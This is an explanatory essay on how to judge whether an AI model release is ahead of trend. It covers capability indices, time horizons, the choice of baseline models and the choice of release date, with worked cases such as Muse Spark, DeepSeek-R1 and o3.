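# Choosing the baseline when judging whether an AI model release jumped ahead of trend

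## What does it mean for a model release to be ahead of trend?

An AI model is ahead of trend when it scores higher on some measure of capability than the trend in earlier models' scores predicts for its release date. According to the essay *How good is Mythos?*, Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview is five to seven months ahead of the trend in Anthropic's own earlier models, and one or two months ahead of the trend in the best models from all laboratories.

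The gap comes mostly from the baseline, meaning the earlier models, their dates and the period used to calculate a new model's expected score. Judgments about whether a model is ahead of trend appear in laboratories' risk assessments as well as in commentary. For example, in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's capabilities in automated AI research as "on the expected trendline of improvement". To understand what such a phrase means, readers need a scale on which to draw the line and a rule for measuring distance from it.

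### From many benchmarks to one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, usually the percentage that a model gets right. No single benchmark can measure progress for long, because weak models all score near 0% and strong ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by putting models and benchmarks on a common scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes a continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

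The method resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at ECI 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at ECI 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

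A single benchmark can misrepresent the size of a jump because the curve is flat at its ends. Going from ECI 145 to 150 adds 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI, but by the same formula, going from 160 to 165 adds about 3.

A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Not every model has to take every test, as long as there is enough overlap. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and gives a total of 264 models. The fit doesn't use release dates, so if the best capability scores climb in a straight line over time, the fit didn't assume that trend, though the spacing of the scores does depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

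The fit determines only relative positions. Adding ten points to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, would leave every predicted score the same. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between them.

Those two models have no error bars, by construction, but all the others do. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The frontier was then rising by about 14 points a year, so the interval amounts to nearly three months of progress in either direction. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data and refits. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 in the table behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.1 in the September edition, a difference equal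 to more than three weeks of progress.

### Time horizons

The other common measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

Steady progress on this measure means a constant doubling time. Going from one hour to two counts as the same amount of progress as going from eight to sixteen, and the logarithm of the horizon plotted against date is a straight line.

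The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), and Epoch AI put a doubling of the horizon at roughly 5 ECI points when it launched the index. But METR's time horizons are now one of the benchmarks that go into the ECI, so a lead on both is weaker evidence than a lead on two independent measures.

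### Measuring a lead in months

The trend line is a straight line through the baseline scores,

f(t) = a + bt

where t is the date in years and b is the slope in points a year. The usual way to choose a and b is least squares, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the scores to the line as small as possible. The residual of a new model is its score minus the line's prediction for its date:

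r = score − f(t)

Dividing by the slope turns points into time:

months ahead of trend = 12r / b

The result is how much longer the trend line would have taken to reach the new model's score. A negative number means the model is behind trend. The ECI's arbitrary units don't affect the result, because rescaling the ECI multiplies r and b by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

A model's lead in time is its residual divided by the baseline's slope, so a lead of many months can be due to a slow baseline. A residual of 3 points is a lead of 2.6 months on a line that rises 14 points a year, and of 6 months on a line that rises 6 points a year. Epoch AI gives these two slopes, 14 for the frontier of reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and 6 for models without that ability.

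For time horizons, the equivalent formula is doubling time × log₂(actual horizon / expected horizon). A model with twice the expected horizon is one doubling time ahead. That is four months if horizons double every four months, and seven months if they double every seven.

A toy example shows the arithmetic. Suppose five models appear at six-month intervals, each of them the best in the world on its release:

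| Release | Month | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 101 |
| 2 | 6 | 105 |
| 3 | 12 | 111 |
| 4 | 18 | 119 |
| 5 | 24 | 124 |

Least squares gives f(t) = 100 + 12t, or one point a month. A sixth model comes out in month 33 and scores 136. The line predicts 133, so the residual is 3 points and the model is three months ahead of trend.

The fit has to exclude the sixth model, because including it raises the line and shrinks the model's lead from 3 months to 1.2.

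A three-month lead is within the range that the first five models would predict. The standard 90% prediction interval for a sixth model in month 33 runs from about 129 to 137, which includes 136. The interval is this wide, even though none of the first five models strayed more than a point from the line, because five points determine a line only loosely and the uncertainty grows with extrapolation.

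Prediction intervals around real baselines are not much narrower. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models is at 162.0 for 9 June 2026, the day Claude Fable 5 came out, with a 90% prediction interval from 158.9 to 166.9. A new frontier model released that day would have had to be more than four months ahead of the line to land above the interval. Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the line, or about two weeks ahead, and the data used to fit the line included Claude Fable 5 itself.

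### A gain, a lead and a change of slope

People who call a release a jump may mean that the model scored much higher than its predecessor, that it scored above the trend line, or that progress has permanently sped up.

The sixth model in the example scored 12 points higher than the fifth, a much larger gain than the earlier ones of 4, 6, 8 and 5. But it came out nine months after the fifth, and the trend line rises 9 points in that time, so its lead is only 3 points. If it had scored 133, its gain would still have been the largest in the series, but it would have had no lead.

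Launch coverage mostly reports gains over earlier models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work. These gains alone don't show whether either release was ahead of trend, because the trend has to be estimated from the dates and scores of earlier models.

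A claim that the slope has changed for good is a claim about future models. In the example, a seventh model released in month 42 would score about 142 if the sixth was a one-off and the field returned to the old line, about 145 if the lead persisted but the pace did not change, and about 154 if the pace doubled from the sixth model onwards. The sixth model scores 136 in all three cases, so its score is not enough to tell them apart.

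*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on Mythos Preview, opens with the claim that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress in two months as would normally take half a year. It then raises the question of whether this is a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. That is the right question, but we need later releases to answer it.

The usual test for a change of slope is to fit a line with one bend and divide the slope after the bend by the slope before it. Ho and colleagues tried this on synthetic data, where they knew whether an acceleration had taken place. With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up together, their method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. But in simulated histories with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They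 recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation and combining it with other evidence. Epoch AI does find one change of slope in the real index, in April 2024, but it had data from a run of later models.

A real acceleration can also be missed at first, because the first releases may look ordinary. If the pace in the toy example doubled tomorrow, a model released three months later would be only 3 points above the old line, well within the expected scatter.

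### The choices behind a baseline

Fitting a trend line requires deciding which models to include, what date to give the new model, and how far back to start. These decisions change the verdict considerably even in the toy example, where five points show steady progress. Suppose the laboratory that made the sixth model also made releases 1, 3 and 5, and that it gave the sixth to a few partners in month 33 but didn't make it generally available, so that any customer could use it, until month 35.

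| Baseline | Expected score | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All five releases, new model dated to month 33 | 133.0 | 3.0 |
| Only the same laboratory's releases (1, 3 and 5) | 132.1 | 4.0 |
| All five releases, new model dated to month 35 | 135.0 | 1.0 |
| Only the last three releases | 134.3 | 1.6 |

The model's score is 136 in every row. The second row compares it with its own lineage, which is the earlier models from the same laboratory. The other rows compare it with the cross-laboratory frontier, which is the best score any laboratory has reached up to a given date.

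Estimates can also disagree because they use different benchmarks, which changes the models' scores as well as the trend line fitted to them. Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which adds internal benchmarks. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.2 on the ECI and about 152.5 on the AECI, so a score from one index can't be compared with a trend line from the other. The two estimates for Mythos Preview at the start of this section use different indexes as well as different baselines.

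Changing the basket of tests behind an index can erase a model's lead. In September 2026, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in a week, and TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* tracked the scores. GPT-6 Astra started at 61, 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 66. Artificial Analysis then dropped a saturated science test and added new evaluations, which cut the gap to 2 points. Three days later it added tests of terminal use and workflow automation, and the two models tied at 53.

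The choice of benchmarks matters this much because capability is not really one number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own statistical model and give examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models fell short of theirs on GeoBench, which tests work with images. Humans fit a single scale even less well. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on specialist science questions, while many models do the reverse, and no single ranking can reproduce both patterns.

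Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, partly to show how much the selection of benchmarks matters. Its *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them to compare long-run progress between fields, because the method scales each index to rise at the overall pace. The indices can still reveal a one-off jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend on the cybersecurity index.

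## Should a model be compared with every laboratory's best or with its maker's earlier models?

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, a year after its previous models, Llama 4. The model's ECI score of 152.6 was six to seven months ahead of the trend in Meta's earlier models but five to six months behind the trend in the best models from all laboratories. The results differ because each trend line is drawn through a different reference set, or group of earlier models.

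### Five reference sets

| Reference set | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Cross-laboratory frontier | Did the best AI available anywhere improve faster than expected? |
| One laboratory's own lineage | Did this laboratory improve faster than it had before? |
| One size tier within a lineage | Did the laboratory get more than expected out of a model of a given size or price? |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | Did freely available AI improve faster than expected? |
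| One country's models | Did this country's laboratories improve faster than they had before? |

The choice between a national and a worldwide baseline matters most for laboratories outside the United States, because American companies made every record-setting model in Epoch AI's table. Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. Eleven Chinese models set a national record between January 2025 and May 2026, and a least-squares line through their scores rises 9.5 points a year and reaches 153.2 on Kimi K3's release date. Kimi K3 was therefore about four points, or five months, ahead of the Chinese trend. It was also six points, or five months, behind Epoch AI's trend line for the world frontier, which was at 163.4 that day.

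Open-weight and Chinese models overlap a good deal, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes open-weight models as behind the frontier by a roughly constant amount of time. But companies join and leave the open-weight set for business reasons. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but kept Muse Spark proprietary, while Baidu kept its earlier models proprietary and then published the weights of ERNIE 4.5. If a strong laboratory stops publishing weights, the open-weight trend can flatten even though no laboratory has slowed down.

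### How the two leads are related

Let s be the new model's score, F(t) the value of the frontier line on its release date, and L(t) the value of the line through its maker's earlier models. Then

s − L(t) = [s − F(t)] + [F(t) − L(t)]

A model's lead over its maker's own trend line equals its lead over the frontier trend line plus the gap between the two lines. That gap explains most disagreements between the two baselines, but it depends only on earlier models, so it contains no information about the new one. For example, if a laboratory's line runs 12 points below the frontier line, a new model that lands 6 points below the frontier line is 6 points above the laboratory's own trend, even though it hasn't advanced the frontier.

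The gap between the two baselines also grows when a laboratory's trend line is flatter than the frontier's. A model released the usual distance behind the frontier will then appear ahead of its laboratory's own trend, and further ahead the later it is released.

The choice hardly matters for a laboratory that usually leads, because its own best earlier model is close to the best from any laboratory. OpenAI, for example, made ten of the thirteen models that set a record in Epoch AI's reasoning series between September 2024 and June 2026, so the cross-laboratory frontier of that period consists largely of OpenAI's own models.

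The identity holds in points but not in months, because converting to months divides each lead by the slope of a different line.

### Muse Spark against both baselines

Meta's baseline here consists of the strongest model from each of five Llama releases: LLaMA-65B (February 2023, 109.7), Llama 2-70B (July 2023, 113.6), Llama 3-70B (April 2024, 122.6), Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024, 129.0) and Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025, 133.0). The frontier baseline consists of the eleven reasoning models that set a record from September 2024 to March 2026. Least squares on Epoch AI's September scores gives these results for 8 April 2026:

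| Baseline | Slope (points a year) | Expected score | Muse Spark's residual | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own lineage | 11.7 | 146.2 | +6.4 | +6.6 |
| Cross-laboratory frontier | 13.4 | 158.8 | −6.3 | −5.6 |

The gap between the lines was 12.7 points, and 6.4 = −6.3 + 12.7.

Measurement error in Muse Spark's score doesn't change either result, because its whole 90% interval, from 150.7 to 156.6, is above Meta's trend line and below the frontier line. Muse Spark scored two points higher, at 154.6, in an earlier edition of the index, which Epoch AI used to analyse how long each model has held the top spot. Using that score would shift both results by about two months in Meta's favour.

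Muse Spark also trails the frontier when scores are compared directly, without a trend line. It scored just below the record of 153.1 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had set nearly five months earlier, in November 2025.

Muse Spark's lead over Meta's own trend line is much less certain. The line is fitted to only five points, one of them well off it, so the 90% prediction interval for April 2026 is wide, from about 139 to 153.5, and includes Muse Spark's score. Meta may well have broken its own trend, but Llama's record was too short and uneven to establish that from one release.

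Later versions haven't closed the gap, although Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meta's efforts to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be accelerating. Muse Spark 1.1, which came out that month, scored 154.3, 1.8 points more than the April version. The frontier line had risen by 3.4 points, so the deficit grew from 6.3 points to 7.9. Version 1.2 was still about 8 points behind in August. These changes are small compared with the error bars, but they don't suggest that Meta was catching up.

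### Are Llama and Muse one lineage?

Comparing a model with its maker's earlier models assumes that those models help predict what the laboratory would do next. There is good reason to doubt this for Meta. Fortune reports that in 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, then reorganised Meta's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model as the first product of a "ground-up overhaul" and says the team spent nine months rebuilding its methods for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls the release a clean break from Llama. Muse Spark is also a reasoning model, unlike any of the five Llama models.

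On the other hand, Meta paid for both model families, and in the same announcement it calls Llama 4 Maverick "our previous model" and measures its efficiency gains against that model.

Llama belongs in Muse Spark's baseline if the question is whether Meta as a company improved faster than its record suggested, but not if the question is whether the Muse team's methods are improving faster than before. In the first case, the reorganisation is a possible cause of the lead. In the second, there was no trend for Muse Spark to be ahead of, because the team had no earlier releases in April 2026.

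### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released R1 on 20 January 2025. Within a week its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% in reaction to the model.

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which it had released 25 days earlier. It turned V3 into a reasoning model by adding reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards the model for reaching correct answers. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7. A line through DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024, 124.6) and V3 would have reached 134.0 by R1's release, so R1 was 5.7 points, or about five months, ahead of DeepSeek's trend.

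OpenAI's o1, which came out five weeks before R1, scores 142.7. The 90% intervals for the two models are close but don't overlap. R1 was 2.6 points, or about two months, behind Epoch AI's frontier line for reasoning models. Few people could have drawn that line in January 2025, because only two of the thirteen models it is based on existed then, but anyone could have compared R1 with o1.

DeepSeek gained 6.6 points between V3 and R1 by adding the reasoning stage, about as much as Muse Spark's whole lead over the Llama line. Meta made the same switch between Maverick and Muse Spark, so much of its apparent leap could come from adopting late a method that OpenAI had introduced in September 2024. This comparison is only suggestive, because the size of the gain surely varies from model to model.

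Much of the public surprise at DeepSeek was not based on a comparison with any baseline. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that few people in the West other than specialists had heard of DeepSeek six months before the paper was written. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk that many of those who reacted had missed earlier steps in a continuing decline in costs.

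### Was DeepSeek on the existing cost trend?

Amodei had made that argument in detail in January 2025. The trend he had in mind was the cost of reaching a given level of capability, and he applied it mainly to V3, which he considered the real innovation. The argument in Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* goes as follows:

1. The cost of training a model to a given level falls by a factor of about 4 a year.
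2. American laboratories had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o up to a year earlier, so an equally good model should now cost 3 to 4 times less.
3. V3 was worse than those models, by an amount equivalent to a further factor of about 2.
4. A model like V3 should therefore cost about 8 times less than they did.
5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" and DeepSeek reported about $6 million for V3, so V3 was "on-trend at best".

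He did think one thing was new, which was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

DeepSeek estimated V3's cost at $5.6 million, and eight times that is about $45 million. On Amodei's assumptions, V3 beat the trend only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost more than that. He didn't give an exact figure for Sonnet, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

The best reply is to dispute the third step. Hugging Face's *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a community article published the same month, objects that Amodei gave the age of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, although the version that outperformed V3 on key tasks was the October upgrade. The ECI scores support this objection, with the June Sonnet at 130.0, V3 at 133.1 and the October Sonnet at 134.3. The 2024 versions of GPT-4o all score below 130.

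If V3 was at least as good as the June models, the extra factor of 2 no longer applies and the expected saving is only 3 to 4 times. V3 would then be ahead of trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost more than about $22 million, which "a few $10M's" suggests it did. This evidence makes "on-trend at best" look too strong, but it isn't conclusive, because V3's 90% interval extends down to 128.6 and Amodei was relying partly on internal tests and real-world coding.

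The Hugging Face article also proposes a different reference set, with one curve for Chinese open models and another for American closed models, and argues that the first had caught up with the second. The choice of reference set also affects the cost argument. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out that DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta had used 30.8 million for Llama 3.1-405B, the strongest open-weight model five months earlier. On a trend of fourfold savings a year, five months should bring a reduction by a factor of about 1.8. The actual reduction was by a factor of 11, and V3 scores four points higher.

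V3 would look even better against a slower trend. Amodei described his factor of 4 as a guess, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists it alongside two lower estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of about 3 a year for open models.

V3 was probably somewhat ahead of the cost trend among American closed models, and far ahead of the best open-weight model before it. The second comparison depends on a single Llama model, which may just have been expensive for what it could do. Meta's efficiency claim for Muse Spark has the same problem. Meta reports that it can now match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, and a tenfold saving in one year is well above the usual three- or fourfold. But Maverick was about 12 points behind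 the frontier when it was released, so it was easier to improve on.

### Biases in a frontier of record-holders

Comparing a model with the frontier avoids the problem of a weak predecessor but has other biases. Epoch AI's frontier includes only models that beat every earlier model on release. By June 2026, Epoch AI's index covered 168 models, and only GPT-4 and 17 later models had led it. Those 17 held the top spot for a median of about seven weeks.

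The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose five equally capable models come out together, and each score has an independent error with a 90% range of ±3 points, which is typical of recent ECI estimates. On average, the top score will be about 2 points too high, which is nearly two months of progress. The real effect is probably smaller, because the models share benchmarks and many errors shift their scores in the same direction.

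This inflation raises the frontier line, so a model picked out in advance, like Muse Spark, will look slightly further behind than it is. The comparison is fairer for a model that attracts attention because it set a record, since it has benefited from the same luck as the models in the baseline. The inflation also tends to flatten the line's slope, because scores for older models are noisier (GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1), which raises the early part of the line more.

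Adding laboratories also raises the best score, even if every score is exact. If laboratories' best models are scattered around a common trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of three will on average be 2.5 points above that trend, and the best of ten will be 4.6 points above it. Growth from three laboratories to ten therefore raises the best score by about 2 points relative to the trend, even if every laboratory keeps improving at the same pace. The best available model really is better, but that doesn't mean individual laboratories are working faster.

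The frontier line includes only models that set a record, so differences of less than a point can decide which models define the trend. In the September table, Claude Opus 4.6 missed the record by 0.1 points on its release in February 2026. In the earlier edition, it scored 0.8 points above the previous record-holder, GPT-5.2 Pro, and missed the record only because GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released the same day, scored higher.

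Because of this selection, the frontier line doesn't describe a typical release from a leading laboratory. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for early April 2026 starts at 156.7, about four points above Muse Spark, but that interval is for the score of the next record-setting model. Falling below it shows that Muse Spark, like most releases, wasn't at the frontier.

Comparing a model with the frontier also often means comparing it with the most expensive version of another model. Five of the thirteen record-holders in the reasoning series are "Pro" versions, which OpenAI sells alongside cheaper ones. GPT-5.4 Pro scores 2.1 points higher than the ordinary GPT-5.4, released the same day. Part of the gap between another laboratory's standard model and the frontier line can therefore come from a difference in product tier.

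### Biases in a single lineage

A maker has usually released few earlier models, so leaving any one of them out of the baseline can change the conclusion. Leaving Maverick out of Meta's baseline cuts Muse Spark's lead from 6.6 months to 2.3, while leaving out Llama 3.1-405B instead raises it to 8.9. By contrast, removing any single model from the eleven-model frontier baseline changes the expected score by less than half a point.

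Llama 3.1-405B and Maverick matter so much partly because they belong to different size tiers. Llama 3.1-405B was far larger than the 65- and 70-billion-parameter models before it, and VentureBeat describes Maverick as Meta's previous "mid-size flagship". The line through the five Llamas therefore follows models that go up a size tier and then back down, which makes Meta's progress look slower towards the end than it may have been.

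Comparing the new model only with earlier models in one size tier would fix this if it belonged to that tier. A line through the five Llamas with 65 or 70 billion parameters, from LLaMA-65B to Llama 3.3 70B, rises 10.5 points a year, and Muse Spark is 10 points, or more than 11 months, ahead of it. But *Life After Llama* notes that Meta hasn't disclosed how many parameters Muse Spark has. Meta describes it as the first step on a scaling ladder, with larger models in development. Outsiders can't tell whether the 70-billion tier is the right comparison.

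Laboratories also change what they are trying to build. DeepSeek's first model in Epoch AI's table is DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from November 2023 that scores just 95.6 on an index of general capability. Including it with V2 and V3 makes DeepSeek's trend line rise 32 points a year and cuts R1's lead over that trend from five months to nine days.

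## Which date should a model be plotted at?

A lab can have a working model for months before anyone outside can use it, so most models have several dates that could reasonably go on a trend chart. The choice of date can change the verdict as much as the choice of earlier models for the baseline. OpenAI's o3 is about five months ahead of the frontier trend if plotted at its announcement date, but only about one month ahead if plotted at its release date.

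### Six candidate dates

| Date | What it measures | How often it is public |
|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | When the laboratory had the raw model | Rarely |
| End of post-training (later stages such as reinforcement learning) | When the laboratory had the finished model | Rarely |
| First internal use | When the model could start helping with the laboratory's own work | Occasionally, and usually afterwards |
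| Announcement with scores | When outsiders learned what the model could do | Almost always |
| Limited access | When selected partners could use the model | Sometimes |
| General availability | When any customer could use the model | Almost always, if it happens |

Nobody appears to have counted how often laboratories publish each date, so the last column is a rough judgement.

The date of training or internal use marks when a laboratory had a model's capabilities, and the date of limited access or general availability marks when people outside the laboratory could use them. An announcement date shows only that the laboratory had the model by that day.

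The order in the table isn't fixed, because internal use of a model can begin before its training ends. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used Mythos during the later stages of its development.

An open-weight model may be available on its developer's servers before its weights are published. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own servers from 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. A trend in open-weight models should use the later date, which takes about a third of a month off Kimi K3's lead. Even then, few people could run the model themselves, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). The paper proposes recording four dates for each model: when it is announced,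 when it is available on a hosted service, when its weights are available, and when a particular kind of user could deploy it.

### Estimating when training ended

The usual stand-in for the end of pre-training is the data cut-off, the date of the latest material in the training data. *LLMLagBench* (2025) collects providers' stated cut-offs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was April 2024, two months before its release. The gap was about four months for Claude Sonnet 4 and eight for Cohere's Command A.

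Training can't end before its latest data exists, so these intervals are roughly the longest that each model's release lag (the time from the end of training to public release) could have been. The true lags are shorter by however long training continued after the cut-off. Some providers state no cut-off, and *LLMLagBench* lists none for Amazon's Nova models or for several of DeepSeek's.

Someone at a laboratory occasionally says when a model was trained. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, or between January and April 2024. If he meant the original version, it was released in June, two to five months after training, and the April cut-off suggests the lag was near the short end. If he meant the October upgrade, the lag was six to nine months. This ambiguity leaves the lag uncertain by several months, which is more than many of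 the leads that people argue about.

Release dates are easier to find, but sources still disagree about them. *LLMLagBench* dates the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 21 August 2024, even though the model's identifier contains the date 20 June.

### What a change of date does to the lead

A model's lead is the time between its own date, d, and the date t* on which the trend line reaches its score:

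lead = t* − d

Plotting a model m months earlier adds m months to its lead, whatever the slope of the trend line, as long as the line stays where it is. The sixth model in the toy example, released in month 33, was three months ahead. If its laboratory had announced it in month 31, plotting it at the announcement date would put it five months ahead.

Moving every model to the end of its training has a much smaller effect. Suppose that all the earlier models had a release lag of ℓ₀ and the new model had a lag of ℓ. The trend line then reaches each score ℓ₀ months earlier, while the new model moves back by ℓ months:

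lead by training date = (t* − ℓ₀) − (d − ℓ) = lead by release date + (ℓ − ℓ₀)

Plotting models by training date instead of release date changes a model's lead over trend only by the difference between its release lag and the usual one. Suppose the sixth model is three months ahead by release date and the usual lag is three months. If its own lag was also three months, it is still three months ahead by training date. If its lag was five months, it is five months ahead, because the laboratory had it two months earlier than its release date would normally imply.

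Release dates are therefore good enough for many purposes, even for measuring progress inside laboratories. You only need to know whether the new model's lag before release was unusual, not how long the lag usually is.

The formula is less exact when the earlier models had different lags, because moving them to their training dates can change the line's slope as well as its position. If release lags grow by one month every year, models released over twelve months have training dates that span only eleven months. A frontier that rises 14 points a year by release date then rises about 15.3 points a year by training date.

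A shrinking release lag can produce a false acceleration. If laboratories cut their lag from six months to two over the course of a year, customers receive sixteen months of training progress in twelve. The release-date trend rises a third faster that year, even though the pace of training progress hasn't changed. The best available model does improve faster, but only until the lag stops shrinking.

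### o3 in December and in April

Epoch AI's model data has one column for the date of publication and another for the release of the version tested. For o3, the two dates are 20 December 2024 and 16 April 2025. Its ECI score in the September 2026 edition is 147.1, and Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models gives these results:

| Date given to o3 | Trend line | Residual | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
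| 20 December 2024 | 141.1 | +5.9 | 5.0 |
| 16 April 2025 | 145.7 | +1.4 | 1.2 |

The line is fitted to data that includes o3 at its April date. Refitting the line without o3 raises the two leads to 5.2 and 1.3 months, still 3.8 months apart.

Whether o3 was a surprise also depends on the choice of date. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval had an upper limit of about 144.4 on the December date, nearly three points below o3's score. By mid-April the upper limit was 148.9, so o3 was within the interval.

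Moving o3 to December would also change the frontier. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record of 144.6 in March 2025, but that would not have been a record if o3 had already been plotted at 147.1. Moving o3 and dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro lowers the slope of a least-squares line from 14.2 to 13.1 points a year. Recent verdicts would change little, because the new line is at 161.5 on 9 June 2026, compared with 162.0 for the original.

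The model OpenAI released in April was not the one it had announced in December, although all of this assumes that it was. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested the December model, which it calls o3-preview. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported a score of 75.7% within the $10,000 compute limit of its public leaderboard, and 87.5% in a configuration that used 172 times as much compute. It called the result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities".

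In April, OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was different from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* describes the production o3 as a different model that accepts images, while the preview worked only with text. The Decoder reports that the released o3 scored 41% on the same benchmark at its low setting and 53% at medium.

The ECI score of 147.1 belongs to the April model. Plotting it in December combines one model's announcement date with another model's score, so the five-month lead doesn't describe any model that existed.

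The preview may have been further ahead than that. On the ECI's curve for ARC-AGI, a score of 53% corresponds to a capability of about 146, close to the released o3's actual ECI score, while the preview's 75.7% corresponds to about 151. A model at 151 in December 2024 would have been roughly eight months ahead of the trend line. This is weak evidence, because it relies on a single benchmark and OpenAI had trained the preview on ARC-AGI's public training set. Still, it suggests that OpenAI could get much better results from a costly experimental system in December than from the model it was ready to sell in April.

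It is best to plot 147.1 in April and keep the December preview's own score as a separate point on a chart of ARC-AGI scores.

### Several versions under one name

Other models also have more than one possible date, though o3's case received more attention. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok-3 mini with a publication date of 19 February 2025, a beta release on 9 April and a later version on 24 June. Its ECI score of 141.0 puts it about two months behind the frontier trend if it is plotted at the first date, four months at the second and six months at the third.

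A publication date can also be too early for the version that produced the score. Epoch AI's data gives every version of GPT-4o the same publication date, 13 May 2024, including one that OpenAI released in March 2025. Plotting that version at its publication date would place it ten months too early.

Some authors stay consistent by following a written rule. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) dates each model by its earliest verifiable public release, which can be a technical report, a model card or an announcement, and keeps that date even if the model is later revised. This is a reasonable rule for a history of who did something first. For a trend in scores, it would repeat the error with o3 unless the scores also came from the earliest version.

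### Mixing date types

A chart that plots earlier models at general availability and the new one at its announcement will make the new model look further ahead of trend than it is. If customers could use earlier models on the day they were announced but get the new one four months after its announcement, a new model that is exactly on trend will appear four months ahead.

*How good is Mythos?* warns that its choice of dates may explain its result, because it dates every model except Mythos Preview by general availability. It also notes that small groups of companies very often get access to models weeks before other customers. For example, Epoch AI's data lists pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, but gives them the public release date. Early access does little harm to a comparison if it lasts about as long for every model. It becomes a problem when one model's limited-access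 period is much longer than usual, or when the chart dates only one model from the start of limited access.

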